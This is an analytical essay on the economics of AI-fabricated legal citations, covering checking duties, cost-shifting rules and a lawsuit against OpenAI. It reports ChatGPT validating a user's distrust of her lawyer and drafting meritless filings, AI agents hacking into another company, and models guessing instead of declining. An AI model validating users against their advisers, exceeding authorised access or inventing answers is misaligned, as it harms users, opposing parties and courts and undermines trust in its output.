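American and English courts depend on each side to test what the other presents. A judge may have many cases to decide in a week, while the opponent has studied this one for months, knows which points matter, and has to prepare an answer. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext argues that checking citations was good lawyering even before generative AI, since a real case may not support the claim or a quotation may be out of context. A lawyer who already meant to read a central case therefore does little extra work to discover that it doesn't exist.

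The check can also protect people other than the client. In the dispute over the dog, fake cases passed through two lawyers and a judge and ended up in a court order. An opponent usually sees a brief before the judge does and can stop the error sooner if the filer responds. In *Doiban*, the opponent reported the problem in April 2025, but the filer's lawyer did not address it until judges questioned him that November.

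The client pays for the check and may get nothing from it. Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, at first thought that lawyers had no general obligation to check an opponent's citations. He reasoned that they should look up the cases that matter, but that many citations support minor points nobody disputes. Westlaw's software can check a whole brief quickly, but the client must still pay a lawyer to examine each flagged item, work out whether it is a fabrication or a typing error, and write up the result. After seeing how judges react, Volokh now advises lawyers who have the software to use it on opponents' filings, though he still doubts that a court would sanction them for missing something.

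One study gives some evidence of how much work remains after software flags a citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes an automated checker built around OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, and tests it on legal excerpts in which about a quarter of the citations contained errors. The checker caught 84.4% of the errors. Its overall accuracy score, a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. Newer models may do better. But an ordinary brief contains fewer errors than the test material, so a larger share of this checker's flags would be false alarms.

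Liu and colleagues also found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than early ones did, and cited less familiar cases. Checking therefore takes the opponent longer, even when every citation is genuine.

*Noland* and *Landberg* weaken the argument that a lawyer owes this check to the client. In both, the opponents won without noticing the false citations. An earlier report might have ended the appeal at less cost, but it could hardly have improved the result. The judges mainly wanted help with their own work, and a rule requiring that help makes a party who did nothing wrong pay for it. The total cost rises when there are several defendants. Had the city and the landowner each checked every citation in Landberg's brief, two clients would have paid for the same work, some of it on issues that concerned only one of them.

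A narrower duty avoids much of this cost. Lawyers would read the authorities that matter to their own client's position and report any falsehood they find, without having to verify everything else. Most lawyers would probably say they already do this.

### Whether a lost fee award works like contributory negligence

Contributory negligence denies compensation to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. The court's refusal to award fees in *Noland* looks similar, because the owners might have recovered something if their lawyers had been more alert. This matters because, when both sides can take care, a defense that requires an expensive check from the victim can lead the injurer to stop checking.

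A successful defense of contributory negligence lets the injurer keep the money, but in *Noland*, Mostafavi still had to pay $10,000. The owners' carelessness mainly changed who received payment. He did avoid paying their legal fees, and to that extent he benefited from their carelessness. A court could remove this benefit by adding the forfeited fees to the penalty, so that the filer would owe the same amount whether or not the opponent had checked.

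Refusing all reimbursement is also a crude way to encourage care. The opponent incurs some costs before it could reasonably have found the errors, and others only because it failed to report them. Denying only the avoidable costs would give the opponent a reason to check promptly without making it bear losses that the filer caused. American courts do something like this under Rule 11 when they refuse to order reimbursement for work that an earlier challenge would have prevented.

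The threat of forfeiture may give an opponent little reason to check, because it matters only if the brief contains an error. If one brief in ten does, and a $1,500 check catches 90% of errors, the award at risk has to exceed about $16,700 before the threat alone justifies checking. Legal fees for a whole appeal could reach this amount, but few of the awards that courts have made for false citations are close to that size.

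### A game between the filer and the opponent

The filer and the opponent each decide whether to check without knowing what the other has done, so each decision depends on what that side expects of the other. Game theorists call this an inspection game. As in the earlier example, an unchecked brief contains an error half the time, the filer's check costs $750, and the opponent's check costs $1,500 and catches 90% of errors. For simplicity, the filer's check now catches every error. When the opponent catches an error, it gains $6,000 from defeating an argument or strengthening its bargaining position, and the filer pays a $10,000 penalty to the court.

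If opponents always checked, a filer who skipped its own check would expect to pay:

0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $4,500

That is far more than $750, so every filer would check. Opponents would then find nothing and stop spending $1,500. Filers would then stop checking too, which would make it worthwhile for opponents to start again. Behavior settles only when each side checks just enough to leave the other with no reason to change.

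If the filer is certain to skip checking, the opponent expects to gain 0.5 × 0.9 × $6,000, or $2,700, from a check before paying for it. Checking therefore breaks even for the opponent when the chance that the filer skipped is $1,500/$2,700, or 55.6%. Checking breaks even for the filer when the chance that the opponent will check is $750/$4,500, or 16.7%. Across many cases, filers skip checking 55.6% of the time and opponents check 16.7% of the time.

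Doubling the penalty to $20,000 halves how often opponents check, because an 8.3% chance of inspection is now enough to keep filers at their break-even point. Filers still skip 55.6% of the time, because the penalty goes to the court and so doesn't affect the opponent's incentive to check. Cutting the cost of the opponent's check to $500 lowers the rate of skipping to $500/$2,700, or 18.5%, because opponents would then check unless most briefs were clean.

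The table shows these results along with two ways of paying the opponent. Its last column gives the share of all briefs that contain an error nobody catches.

| Rule or cost | Filers skip checking | Opponents check | Briefs with an uncaught error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 to the court | 55.6% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| $20,000 to the court | 55.6% | 8.3% | 25.7% |
| $10,000 to the court, opponent's check costs $500 | 18.5% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
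| $10,000 to the court and $1,500 to the opponent | 44.4% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| $10,000 to the opponent | 20.8% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Who receives the money therefore matters a great deal. If the whole $10,000 goes to the opponent, a catch is worth $16,000 to it instead of $6,000, and filers have to check far more often before checking stops being worthwhile for opponents. Raising a penalty paid to the opponent does reduce skipping, to 12.8% at $20,000. Repaying only the cost of the check helps less. However, a large reward may lead opponents to argue over trivial mistakes.

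The $6,000 gain is an assumed figure for an important citation. If a catch is worth less than about $3,333 to the opponent, the opponent will not pay $1,500 to check, even when it knows that the filer didn't check. The uncontroversial citations on minor points that Volokh describes fall into this group.

In the same game, requiring opponents to check every brief would lead all filers to check their own, since a filer who didn't would face an expected penalty of $4,500. Opponents would then spend $1,500 a brief and find no errors, although randomly checking slightly more than one brief in six would have the same effect on filers. But once the errors disappear, no opponent has a reason to keep checking, so somebody else would have to order or pay for the random checks.

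Real lawyers are less calculating than this. Many check because they would be ashamed not to, and an odd citation can prompt an opponent to look more closely. The figures are useful mainly for showing which changes affect the filer and which affect the opponent.

A second qualification is that the court may catch some errors itself. If judges and their clerks catch a share r of errors without help, a filer that skips its check expects to pay at least 0.5 × r × $10,000. This exceeds the $750 cost of checking when r is above 15%, so filers then always check, even if no opponent does. With a $20,000 penalty, the court needs to catch only 7.5% of errors, so a higher fine can improve behavior after all when the court does some of its own checking. At $3,000, the median recorded American sanction on lawyers, the court would have to catch half.

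A small amount of checking by the court may make matters slightly worse. Suppose the court catches 10% of errors, and the opponent gains as much from those as from errors it finds itself. Opponents then check less, because the court may find the errors for them, and the share of filers who skip checking rises from 55.6% to 61.7%. Refusing to pay opponents for errors that the court found, as in *Noland*, partly offsets this incentive to wait.

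### Who finds the errors

No published count shows how often opponents, rather than courts, detect false citations. Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025 that opposing lawyers often point them out and judges sometimes find them, but gave no percentages. In the 114 American cases that Pfefferkorn examined, opposing lawyers, the court or both found the false citations, but she did not separate these groups. Vaquill describes 19 cases in detail and credits the opponent with raising the errors in three of them (*Mata*, *Doiban* and *Gauthier v. Goodyear*). For most of the others, it does not say who noticed first.

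The missing percentage can't be calculated from the cases in which judges criticized opponents, because a judge makes that complaint only after finding an error that the opponent missed. Errors that opponents do find are also less likely to leave a public record. Barago reports that in April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell about false citations in a bankruptcy motion. Sullivan & Cromwell chose to tell the court, but if a filer quietly withdraws a paper during Rule 11's 21-day period, the judge may have nothing to write about.

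A manageable project would be to read the decisions in Charlotin's database and record who first raised each error. This would show what share of the caught errors was found by opponents and what share by courts. The 15% in the game is instead a share of all errors, including those that everyone misses. To estimate it, researchers would have to collect briefs on which courts have already ruled and the opponent raised no concern, check every citation, and see what share of the errors the judges had noticed.

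## The view that the loser should pay

Penalties for false citations do not cover much of what an opponent has to read. A self-represented litigant with a chatbot can send two hundred pages in which every citation is genuine but hardly anything helps decide the case. The opponent must still pay a lawyer to read them, and has no error to complain about. Under the English rule, an opponent who wins recovers that expense, or at least the reasonable part of it.

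### Buckland's proposal

In September 2026, Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor (the minister responsible for the courts in England and Wales), urged English judges to use costs orders against what he called "AI slop". He told a conference on costs law that AI had changed the economics of litigation (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). Lawyers' fees used to limit how much people submitted to the courts. Now a self-represented litigant can use AI to turn a grievance into a statement of claim, witness statements, a written argument and a list of authorities at almost no expense. Buckland wants the risk of a costs order to discourage long-winded submissions, as lawyers' fees once did.

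*Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice* (Howell, 2026) describes a similar problem at Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal and other workplace disputes. The commission estimated that claims had risen by 70% in three years and attributed part of the rise to AI. It also found that AI-written applications tended to be longer, left out key information and took more time to process.

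Buckland sees no need for new costs rules. He relies on Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern most civil cases in England and Wales, and asks only for confirmation that "AI-generated conduct is still conduct within the meaning of those rules". Part 44, as published by the Ministry of Justice, says the unsuccessful party generally pays the successful party's costs, but the judge may order otherwise after considering how both sides behaved. The judge can consider whether it was reasonable to raise a particular point, and can make a party pay for particular steps. If a party behaved unreasonably or improperly, the judge can refuse that party its costs or make it pay the costs it caused. Unlike a wasted costs order, this power applies to people without lawyers.

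Part 44 also affects how much the loser pays. Normally the winner recovers only costs that are proportionate to the dispute, and the loser gets the benefit of any doubt. But the judge considers extra work caused by the loser's conduct when deciding what is proportionate, so the winner can justify a larger bill for answering a needlessly long document. For worse behavior, the judge can assess costs on the "indemnity basis", which drops the proportionality test and gives the winner the benefit of the doubt.

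Buckland does not want judges to treat every self-represented litigant as a nuisance, since many cannot afford a lawyer. He distinguishes uninformed use of AI, such as honestly believing a chatbot's false account of the law, from irresponsible use, such as continuing to cite a case after learning that it does not exist. An uninformed user may need some education. He would have courts tell litigants at the start that they may use AI but must check their authorities and factual statements, keep documents proportionate, and leave out irrelevant or repetitive material. Courts could add that unreasonable expense resulting from AI may count against a litigant when the judge decides costs.

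After such a warning, a litigant can hardly claim not to have known. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has also asked for court guidance on the obligations of everyone who uses AI in court, including self-represented litigants (Clarkslegal's *Litigation and artificial intelligence*). Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose that use and check that the material is accurate and relevant (Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*).

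The warning will be fair only if judges apply it to what a document contains and how much work it causes. Alan Ma of Birmingham City University complains that judges have begun to give less weight to submissions that look as if ChatGPT wrote them, and that many self-represented litigants suffer for using AI honestly (New Law Journal's *AI in the dock*).

### How cheap filing changes the decision to sue

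Buckland's argument is strongest where AI lowers only one side's costs. Suppose a plaintiff could win $50,000 and each side would spend $20,000 on lawyers. In the basic filing model, suing is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 40% under the American rule or 44.4% under the English rule. If she replaces her lawyer with a chatbot and spends $500 while the defendant still spends $20,000, the American threshold falls to 1%, but the English threshold falls only to 29.1%. The English threshold is what she would pay if she lost, $20,500, divided by the sum of that amount and the $50,000 award.

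| Situation | American rule | English rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides spend $20,000 | 40% | 44.4% |
| Plaintiff spends $500, defendant $20,000 | 1% | 29.1% |
| Same, but AI documents raise the defendant's costs to $30,000 | 1% | 37.9% |
| Plaintiff spends $500, defendant uses AI too and spends $5,000 | 1% | 9.9% |
| Plaintiff spends $500, defendant $20,000, but can collect only $1,000 | 1% | 2.9% |

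Suppose a plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning. Under the American rule she expects to gain $4,500 by suing, so she sues, and the defendant has to spend $20,000. Under the English rule she expects to lose $13,450, so she does not sue.

The English rule still discourages weak claims because the claimant's decision to sue depends partly on the defendant's costs, which her chatbot has not reduced. If her documents make more work for the defendant, she needs a higher chance of winning for suing to be worthwhile. If the defendant finds a cheap way to answer them, a lower chance is enough, but each weak claim also does less damage.

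The rule also affects how much she files once she has sued. Suppose she has a 30% chance of winning, AI can write another long submission for $1, and the defendant's lawyers will charge $2,000 to answer it. Under the American rule, she should file it if it improves her chance of winning by at least 0.002 percentage points. Under the English rule, it has to improve her chance by about two percentage points. This is the restraint on long-windedness that Buckland has in mind.

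All this assumes that the defendant can collect. If a court could take only $1,000 from the plaintiff, the English threshold is 2.9%, and the rule deters little more than the American one. Partial recovery weakens the rule less. If the defendant can recover 60% of its costs, which is within the typical range for winners of British patent cases, the plaintiff still needs about a 20% chance of winning.

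Doing without a lawyer lowers a plaintiff's threshold much more than having a lawyer who works faster. *AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) cites an experiment in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32%. If a lawyer passed on a 32% saving to the plaintiff, the plaintiff's threshold would fall from 40% to 27.2% under the American rule and from 44.4% to 40.2% under the English rule.

### Objections and replies

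The loser-pays rule encourages spending on contested points, especially by a side that is confident of winning. A confident defendant's lawyers may trace citations in an AI-written claim even when those citations could never affect the result. The proportionality test limits this spending by letting a judge disallow the excess. A plaintiff's poverty also limits it. If she can pay only $1,000, the defendant can't recover anything he spends beyond that, so he has good reason to economize. Her inability to pay more also gives her little reason to hold back.

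A more serious worry is that the rule deters people with good claims. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) recalls his 2016 review of the English civil courts, in which he found very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims. He blamed both the cost of lawyers and the risk of having to pay the opponent's costs. AI now offers such claimants a passable statement of their case for little more than the court fee, which removes much of the first obstacle. But under a strict loser-pays rule, they still face the same risk of having to pay the opponent's costs.

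Suppose the plaintiff who spends $500 has a 60% chance of winning. She ends up either $49,500 ahead or $500 behind under the American rule, and either $50,000 ahead or $20,500 behind under the English rule. Her expected gain under the English rule is still $21,800, but somebody with $25,000 in savings might well decide not to risk most of it. Somebody with no savings has much less to lose. So the English rule deters people of modest means most, because they have savings to lose and could not easily bear the loss.

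England already makes an exception for personal injury claimants. A defendant who wins can normally enforce a costs order only up to the amount of any damages, costs and interest that the claimant received, so a claimant who simply loses pays the defendant nothing. This protects cautious people, but in the example it also lets a claimant with a chatbot sue with about a 1% chance of winning. Exceptions to the protection reduce this problem, although none covers a weak but arguable claim. Defendants can enforce costs in full if the court strikes out the claim because it had no reasonable grounds, abused the court's process, or involved conduct likely to obstruct a just result. They can also do so, with the court's permission, if the claim was fundamentally dishonest.

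Buckland's answer to the same worry is that a judge could use discretion and order a litigant who made an honest mistake to pay less than one who ignored a warning. That is fairer once the case is over, but a person deciding whether to sue has to guess what a judge will think a year or two later, and cautious people are likely to assume the worst.

The third objection is that an honest opponent recovers the cost of checking only by winning. In the earlier example of ten briefs that each cost $1,500 to check, opponents recovered $3,000 under a fault-based rule, for the two briefs that contained false citations. If the briefs come from ten separate cases and the opponents win six, they recover $9,000 under loser pays, including for briefs that turned out to be clean. But if both opponents who found false citations lose, they recover nothing, although they have the best claim to the money. Judges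 can prevent this by ordering the filer to pay for the checking alone, as Part 44 allows. In that case, opponents would recover $12,000 under the two rules combined.

If a party wins despite its false citations, a simple loser-pays rule would make the opponent pay for the research that produced them. The rule may also make false citations more tempting. If an undetected fake raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by five percentage points, it is worth $2,500 to her under the American rule and $3,525 under the English rule, where winning also saves her from paying the defendant's costs.

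English courts can reduce the costs awarded to a winner who cites false authorities, as the judge did in *Ayinde*. But this reply, like the one about particular steps, depends on proving fault. The loser-pays rule also attaches a financial cost to weak claims and excessive paperwork when nobody has cited anything false.

### Cheaper litigation and settlement

Thompson argues that AI will make settlement less likely under both cost rules. In his example, a buyer blames a dealer for carelessly selling a van that exploded. As the cost of a trial falls, the buyer holds out for more and the dealer offers less, so there are fewer amounts that both would accept.

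The table shows how this applies to a $50,000 claim. The buyer puts his chance of winning at 60%, and the dealer puts it at 40%.

| Cost of a trial | Possible settlements, American rule | Possible settlements, English rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 each | $10,000 to $40,000 | $14,000 to $36,000 |
| $10,000 each | $20,000 to $30,000 | $22,000 to $28,000 |
| $4,000 each | None | None |
| Buyer $500, dealer $20,000 | $29,500 to $40,000 | $21,800 to $28,200 |

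When both sides' costs are halved, the settlement range shrinks by $20,000 under the American rule and by $16,000 under the English. In general, Thompson finds that the reduction under the English rule equals the reduction under the American rule multiplied by 1 − P + D, where P and D are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. When both parties are optimistic, this factor is below one, so a cut in costs shrinks the English range by less. But the English range starts out narrower and disappears first as costs fall. In the example, settlement becomes impossible once combined costs fall below $12,500 under the English rule and $10,000 under the American.

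The last row matters more for Buckland's argument. When AI helps only the buyer, settlement is still possible, but the American rule gives him a better bargain. If the parties split the difference, he gets $34,750, compared with $25,000 when each side had to spend $20,000. He gets the extra $9,750 because a trial is now cheap for him and still expensive for the dealer, not because his claim is any stronger. Under the English rule the midpoint stays at $25,000, because either side may end up paying both bills. It stays exactly the same only because the two sides' estimates average 50%, but the English rule removes most of the buyer's advantage in any fairly even case.

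Thompson also considers hopeless claims that people bring only to get a settlement. Suppose such a claim costs $2,000 to file and $1,500 to answer. The defendant will pay no more than $1,500 to settle, so nobody files. If AI lowers the filing cost to $50, any settlement between $50 and $1,500 leaves both sides better off than a fight. These claims therefore become more common if AI reduces the cost of filing faster than the cost of answering. In his model, a plaintiff with a hopeless claim drops it as soon as the defendant hires a lawyer. In England, a claimant who drops a case normally owes the defendant's costs, so a defendant who recognizes a hopeless claim and can collect those costs has no reason to settle. However, a litigant who believes a chatbot's account of the law may not drop the case.

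Thompson's prediction about settlement assumes that the parties' estimates of how a trial will end do not change. He notes that AI may also help people predict the outcome. If it brought the two estimates together, the parties could settle however cheap a trial became. But chatbots could equally make both sides more confident, and his model does not show which is more likely.

More trials can also have benefits. Thompson thinks cheaper litigation will speed up the replacement of inefficient rules in accident law, because people will be able to afford to challenge them. Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease*, expects that if AI makes legal work much cheaper, more plaintiffs will be able to defend their rights, and defendants with strong cases will be less willing to buy off nuisance claims. A costs rule that brought filings back down to their old level would lose some of these benefits.

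### When both sides use AI

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the defendant buying the same tools as the plaintiff, with no change in who pays, will not solve the problem. Clients want outcomes, such as a dismissed claim, and the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side's work is better. If both sides can produce twice as much, each may have to do so to stay level.

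In the earlier example where each side's share of total spending decided a fifth of the result, each side spent $5,000 under the American rule and $12,500 under the English rule. Suppose AI lets both sides buy ten times as much legal work per dollar. Neither side's share changes, so neither has a reason to spend less. Both still spend the same amount, and the judge has ten times as much to read. If only the plaintiff has the AI, spending under the American rule falls to about $1,650 a side, because it is no longer worth the money for the defendant to try to match the plaintiff's work.

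Curl and colleagues take their historical evidence from discovery. Digital search could have made document review cheaper, but there were also far more documents to request, and lawyers could wear the other side down by requesting or delivering large numbers of them. Big American companies reported that their average spending on major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial. These figures come from companies and lawyers with an interest in limiting discovery, and Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence cannot establish how much of the cost digitization caused.

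Escalation is a problem for the loser-pays view. The English rule restrains a plaintiff who expects to lose, but it raises spending when the two sides are evenly matched, and in the example it makes the amount of AI-written material two and a half times as large. Limits on document length would restrain both sides whoever expected to win, and Curl and colleagues mention page limits as one reason the escalation might stop. The proportionality test in Part 44 also restrains spending, but courts apply it only after the lawyers have done the work.

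The loser's payment also goes to the winner, but the court bears much of the burden. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and moderate claims, which AI can draft in seconds but a judge needs far longer to read. A decade ago the English civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but the pandemic wiped it out, so taxpayers would have to fund any extra judges.

### The UK cases and employment tribunals

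If cost rules strongly affected how carefully people used AI, false citations might be most common where the loser does not usually pay. The British cases appear to fit this pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee, contains 100 British entries involving confirmed or suspected AI errors and false citations. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, more than any other court or tribunal. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals on matters such as tax and immigration, has 21%, the High Court 17% and the Upper Tribunal 16%. Lee provisionally classes 64% of the entries as involving self-represented litigants, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

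Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, and Parliament designed them for people without lawyers. Costs there are "the exception rather than the rule" (Employment Tribunal's *Gavin Tickner v DHL Services Limited*). The tribunal must consider an order if a party acted vexatiously, abusively, disruptively or otherwise unreasonably, or if a claim or defense had no reasonable prospect of success (Employment Tribunal's *Mr M Saleh v Global Support Services UK Ltd*). It may take the party's ability to pay into account. Employment tribunals therefore already have a fault-based power much like the one Buckland relies on, without the general rule that the loser pays.

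Employment tribunals seldom order the loser to pay costs. *Cost Orders in the Employment Tribunal* reports 192 awards in 2023/24, against 97,489 new cases. Employers and other respondents received 153 of them, and the median award was £3,000. If each of those 153 awards had been £3,000, they would average less than £5 per new case, although the average award was probably higher than the median. From 2007/08 to 2023/24, 0.37% of claims led to a costs award, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rising tribunal claims and cost awards*.

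Employment tribunals, meanwhile, received 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and had 70,000 open at the end of June (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). Judges have warned that AI is adding to the number and complexity of submissions (Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*), but they describe the evidence on complexity as anecdotal (EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026)). Caseloads also change for many other reasons. Over the same year, benefit appeals rose by 55% and immigration appeals fell by 21%, although people bringing either kind could use the same chatbots.

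Lee's percentages cannot show what the cost rule contributes, because they are shares of the errors he knows about and nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings in each court. A quarter of the entries come from employment tribunals and only 5% from the County Court. That could be because people in the tribunals are careless, because so many of them have no lawyer, or because the tribunals publish more of their decisions. Self-representation is especially hard to separate from the cost rule because tribunals limit costs orders so that people can come without lawyers, and the two nearly always appear together. Lee warns that the figures do not establish comparative rates of error, that some entries are only suspected or disputed, and that the total counts research entries rather than separate judgments.

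False citations also reach the High Court, where the loser normally pays, but its 17% figure does not show whether there would be more of them under another rule. Researchers could find out by checking random samples of filings from one tribunal before and after a change in its costs rule, comparing self-represented litigants only with each other. Official statistics would not help much at present because the government has suspended its annual figures on representation and costs awards in employment tribunals while it moves cases to a new computer system.

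## The view that the AI developer should pay

An order against the filer is worth little if the filer has no money. One American insurer has therefore asked a court to make the chatbot's developer pay. The developer built the tool and can afford the bill. Unlike the filer, it can also make the output more accurate for every user.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019. It stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. The insurer made a payment, Dela Torre gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

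This account of what happened next comes mainly from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI, most of which no court has tested. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he answered that the settlement ruled this out. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen that ChatGPT had drafted. A judge denied it three weeks later, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She also filed 21 other motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in that case.

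In March 2025 she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit she had brought against two other companies. Over the next year, with ChatGPT's help, she filed 44 motions, memoranda, demands and other requests in that case. She also filed 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One motion demanded medical evidence that the insurer's lawyer had really been hurt in an accident, although the judge had already given him the extra time he needed. Another filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist.

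Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each filing in the two lawsuits. It identifies only one invented case, so looking up citations can account for very little of that sum. The company presumably spent most of the money on reading and answering requests that had no chance of success.

In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, not Dela Torre, for the $300,000 and another $10 million in punitive damages. The insurer also wants an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to recoup legal costs. Suing the developer is a way around three obstacles. Under the American rule, Nippon Life pays its own lawyers even when it wins. Rule 11 applies only to the people who present a paper to the court. Dela Torre had also told the court she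 was poor, so an order against her might have been uncollectible.

The punitive claim is harder to justify as cost recovery. Damages of $10.3 million for a $300,000 loss would fit the theory of incomplete detection only if about one in 34 such losses led to a successful claim.

### The legal claims and OpenAI's answer

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract. Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. It argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT. It also argues that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to keep users engaged.

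The insurer also accuses OpenAI of assisting an abuse of process, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose. It alleges that Dela Torre filed the documents to punish the insurer and could not have kept filing so many without ChatGPT.

Nippon Life's last claim is that OpenAI practiced law without a license. The Illinois statute it relies on forbids any unlicensed "person" to practice. Curtis-Ives (2026), in *ChatGPT on trial*, considers this the most novel and difficult of the claims, because the court must decide whether the statute covers a company that runs a chatbot. A 1917 Illinois statute bans corporations from providing legal services and looks like a better fit, but Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Nippon Life did not plead it.

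In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was a matter of her own conduct for the judge in her cases to decide. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's position as being that any complaint should go to the people who misuse the chatbot.

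Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice but describes it as a program that predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms is also useful without intending anything. Unlike a book of forms, though, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and advise the client to distrust it.

Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, regardless of whether ChatGPT can intend anything, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its product. It also alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because the company monitors them. It later cited an OpenAI report on AI agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" and as "knowing" certain facts. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about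 it.

None of the three claims depends on whether ChatGPT's output was accurate. If *Carr v. Gateway* had been real, Nippon Life could have made almost the same complaint. A ruling on what "person" means or on whether OpenAI intended the breach therefore would not settle who should pay for checking AI output in general.

### What a developer can do that users cannot

The economic argument is that the developer is the least-cost avoider of some errors. Suppose people use a chatbot to write 100,000 briefs a year, half of the briefs contain an error, and $5 million of engineering would cut that share to 30%. The change would prevent 20,000 errors at $250 each. In the earlier example, a filer's $750 check removed an error 47.5% of the time, or about $1,580 per error removed.

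If filers check anyway, they catch 95% of errors themselves, so the engineering prevents only 1,000 errors from reaching an opponent, at a cost of $5,000 each. That is still less than the $12,000 of harm each uncaught error causes in the example.

Developers also have better information. OpenAI can test a model on thousands of questions before releasing it, while someone who goes to court once in her life cannot tell from a fluent answer how often the system is wrong. A developer can also spread losses that most individuals could never pay. If one user in 20,000 caused a $300,000 loss each year, an extra $15 a year from each user would cover it. But careful users would pay the same $15 as reckless ones, and users of a free service would pay nothing.

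Bloomberg Government's commentators, who are practicing lawyers, also argue that AI companies unfairly "free ride" on the legal profession. Lawyers who give reckless advice face malpractice claims and professional discipline, but AI companies sell something similar without those risks.

There is good evidence that a developer's choices affect how often a model makes things up. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. One of its measures is the share of questions a model guessed on instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly. In the firm's tests in the fall of 2026, this share ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

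Differences between models from one developer are especially good evidence that developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, though some other models had become less accurate as they guessed less. The firm blames guessing partly on tests that reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, which encourages developers to train models that attempt every question. Liability would give developers a financial reason to reduce wrong answers.

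These figures are not error rates for legal filings. They leave out how often each model answers correctly, which also affects how often it is wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, declining the others, is wrong 5% of the time, while one that answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to a tenth of the rest is wrong 6% of the time. Writing a brief is also a different task from answering a factual question, and many people write briefs with tools that search for cases.

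### Why companies check too little

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a more general argument for liability. When a company checks the AI work it puts into use, it pays the whole cost. Much of the benefit goes to others, partly because they suffer less harm from bad output and partly because checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that everyone can use. In their model, a company increases its effort v until:

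k′(v) = θ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(V)

The left side is the cost of a little more checking, which rises with effort. On the right, L is the amount of AI work in use, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how well that work matches what people want. V is the total checking effort of all companies, and s′(V) is the increase in the verified share of AI work from a little more effort. Together, these terms give the harm that the extra effort prevents. The company bears only a fraction θ of that harm, so it counts only that fraction as a benefit.

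Suppose each extra hour of checking prevents $1,000 of harm, and the first hour costs $20, the second $40, the third $60 and so on. Checking is worth its cost up to the fiftieth hour. A company that bears all of the harm will check for 50 hours, one that bears 30% of it will check for 15, and one that bears none will not check at all.

Liability raises θ. In a related part of the paper, the amount a company should spend on checking rises with what it pays for unverified failures and with how much AI it uses, and falls as the AI becomes more reliable. Catalini and colleagues also expect liability to change what companies sell. If buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, cheap unchecked work drives out the rest. Once liability makes failures expensive, a supplier can compete by guaranteeing its results. They call this part of the paper a sketch and offer no data on how much checking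 would increase.

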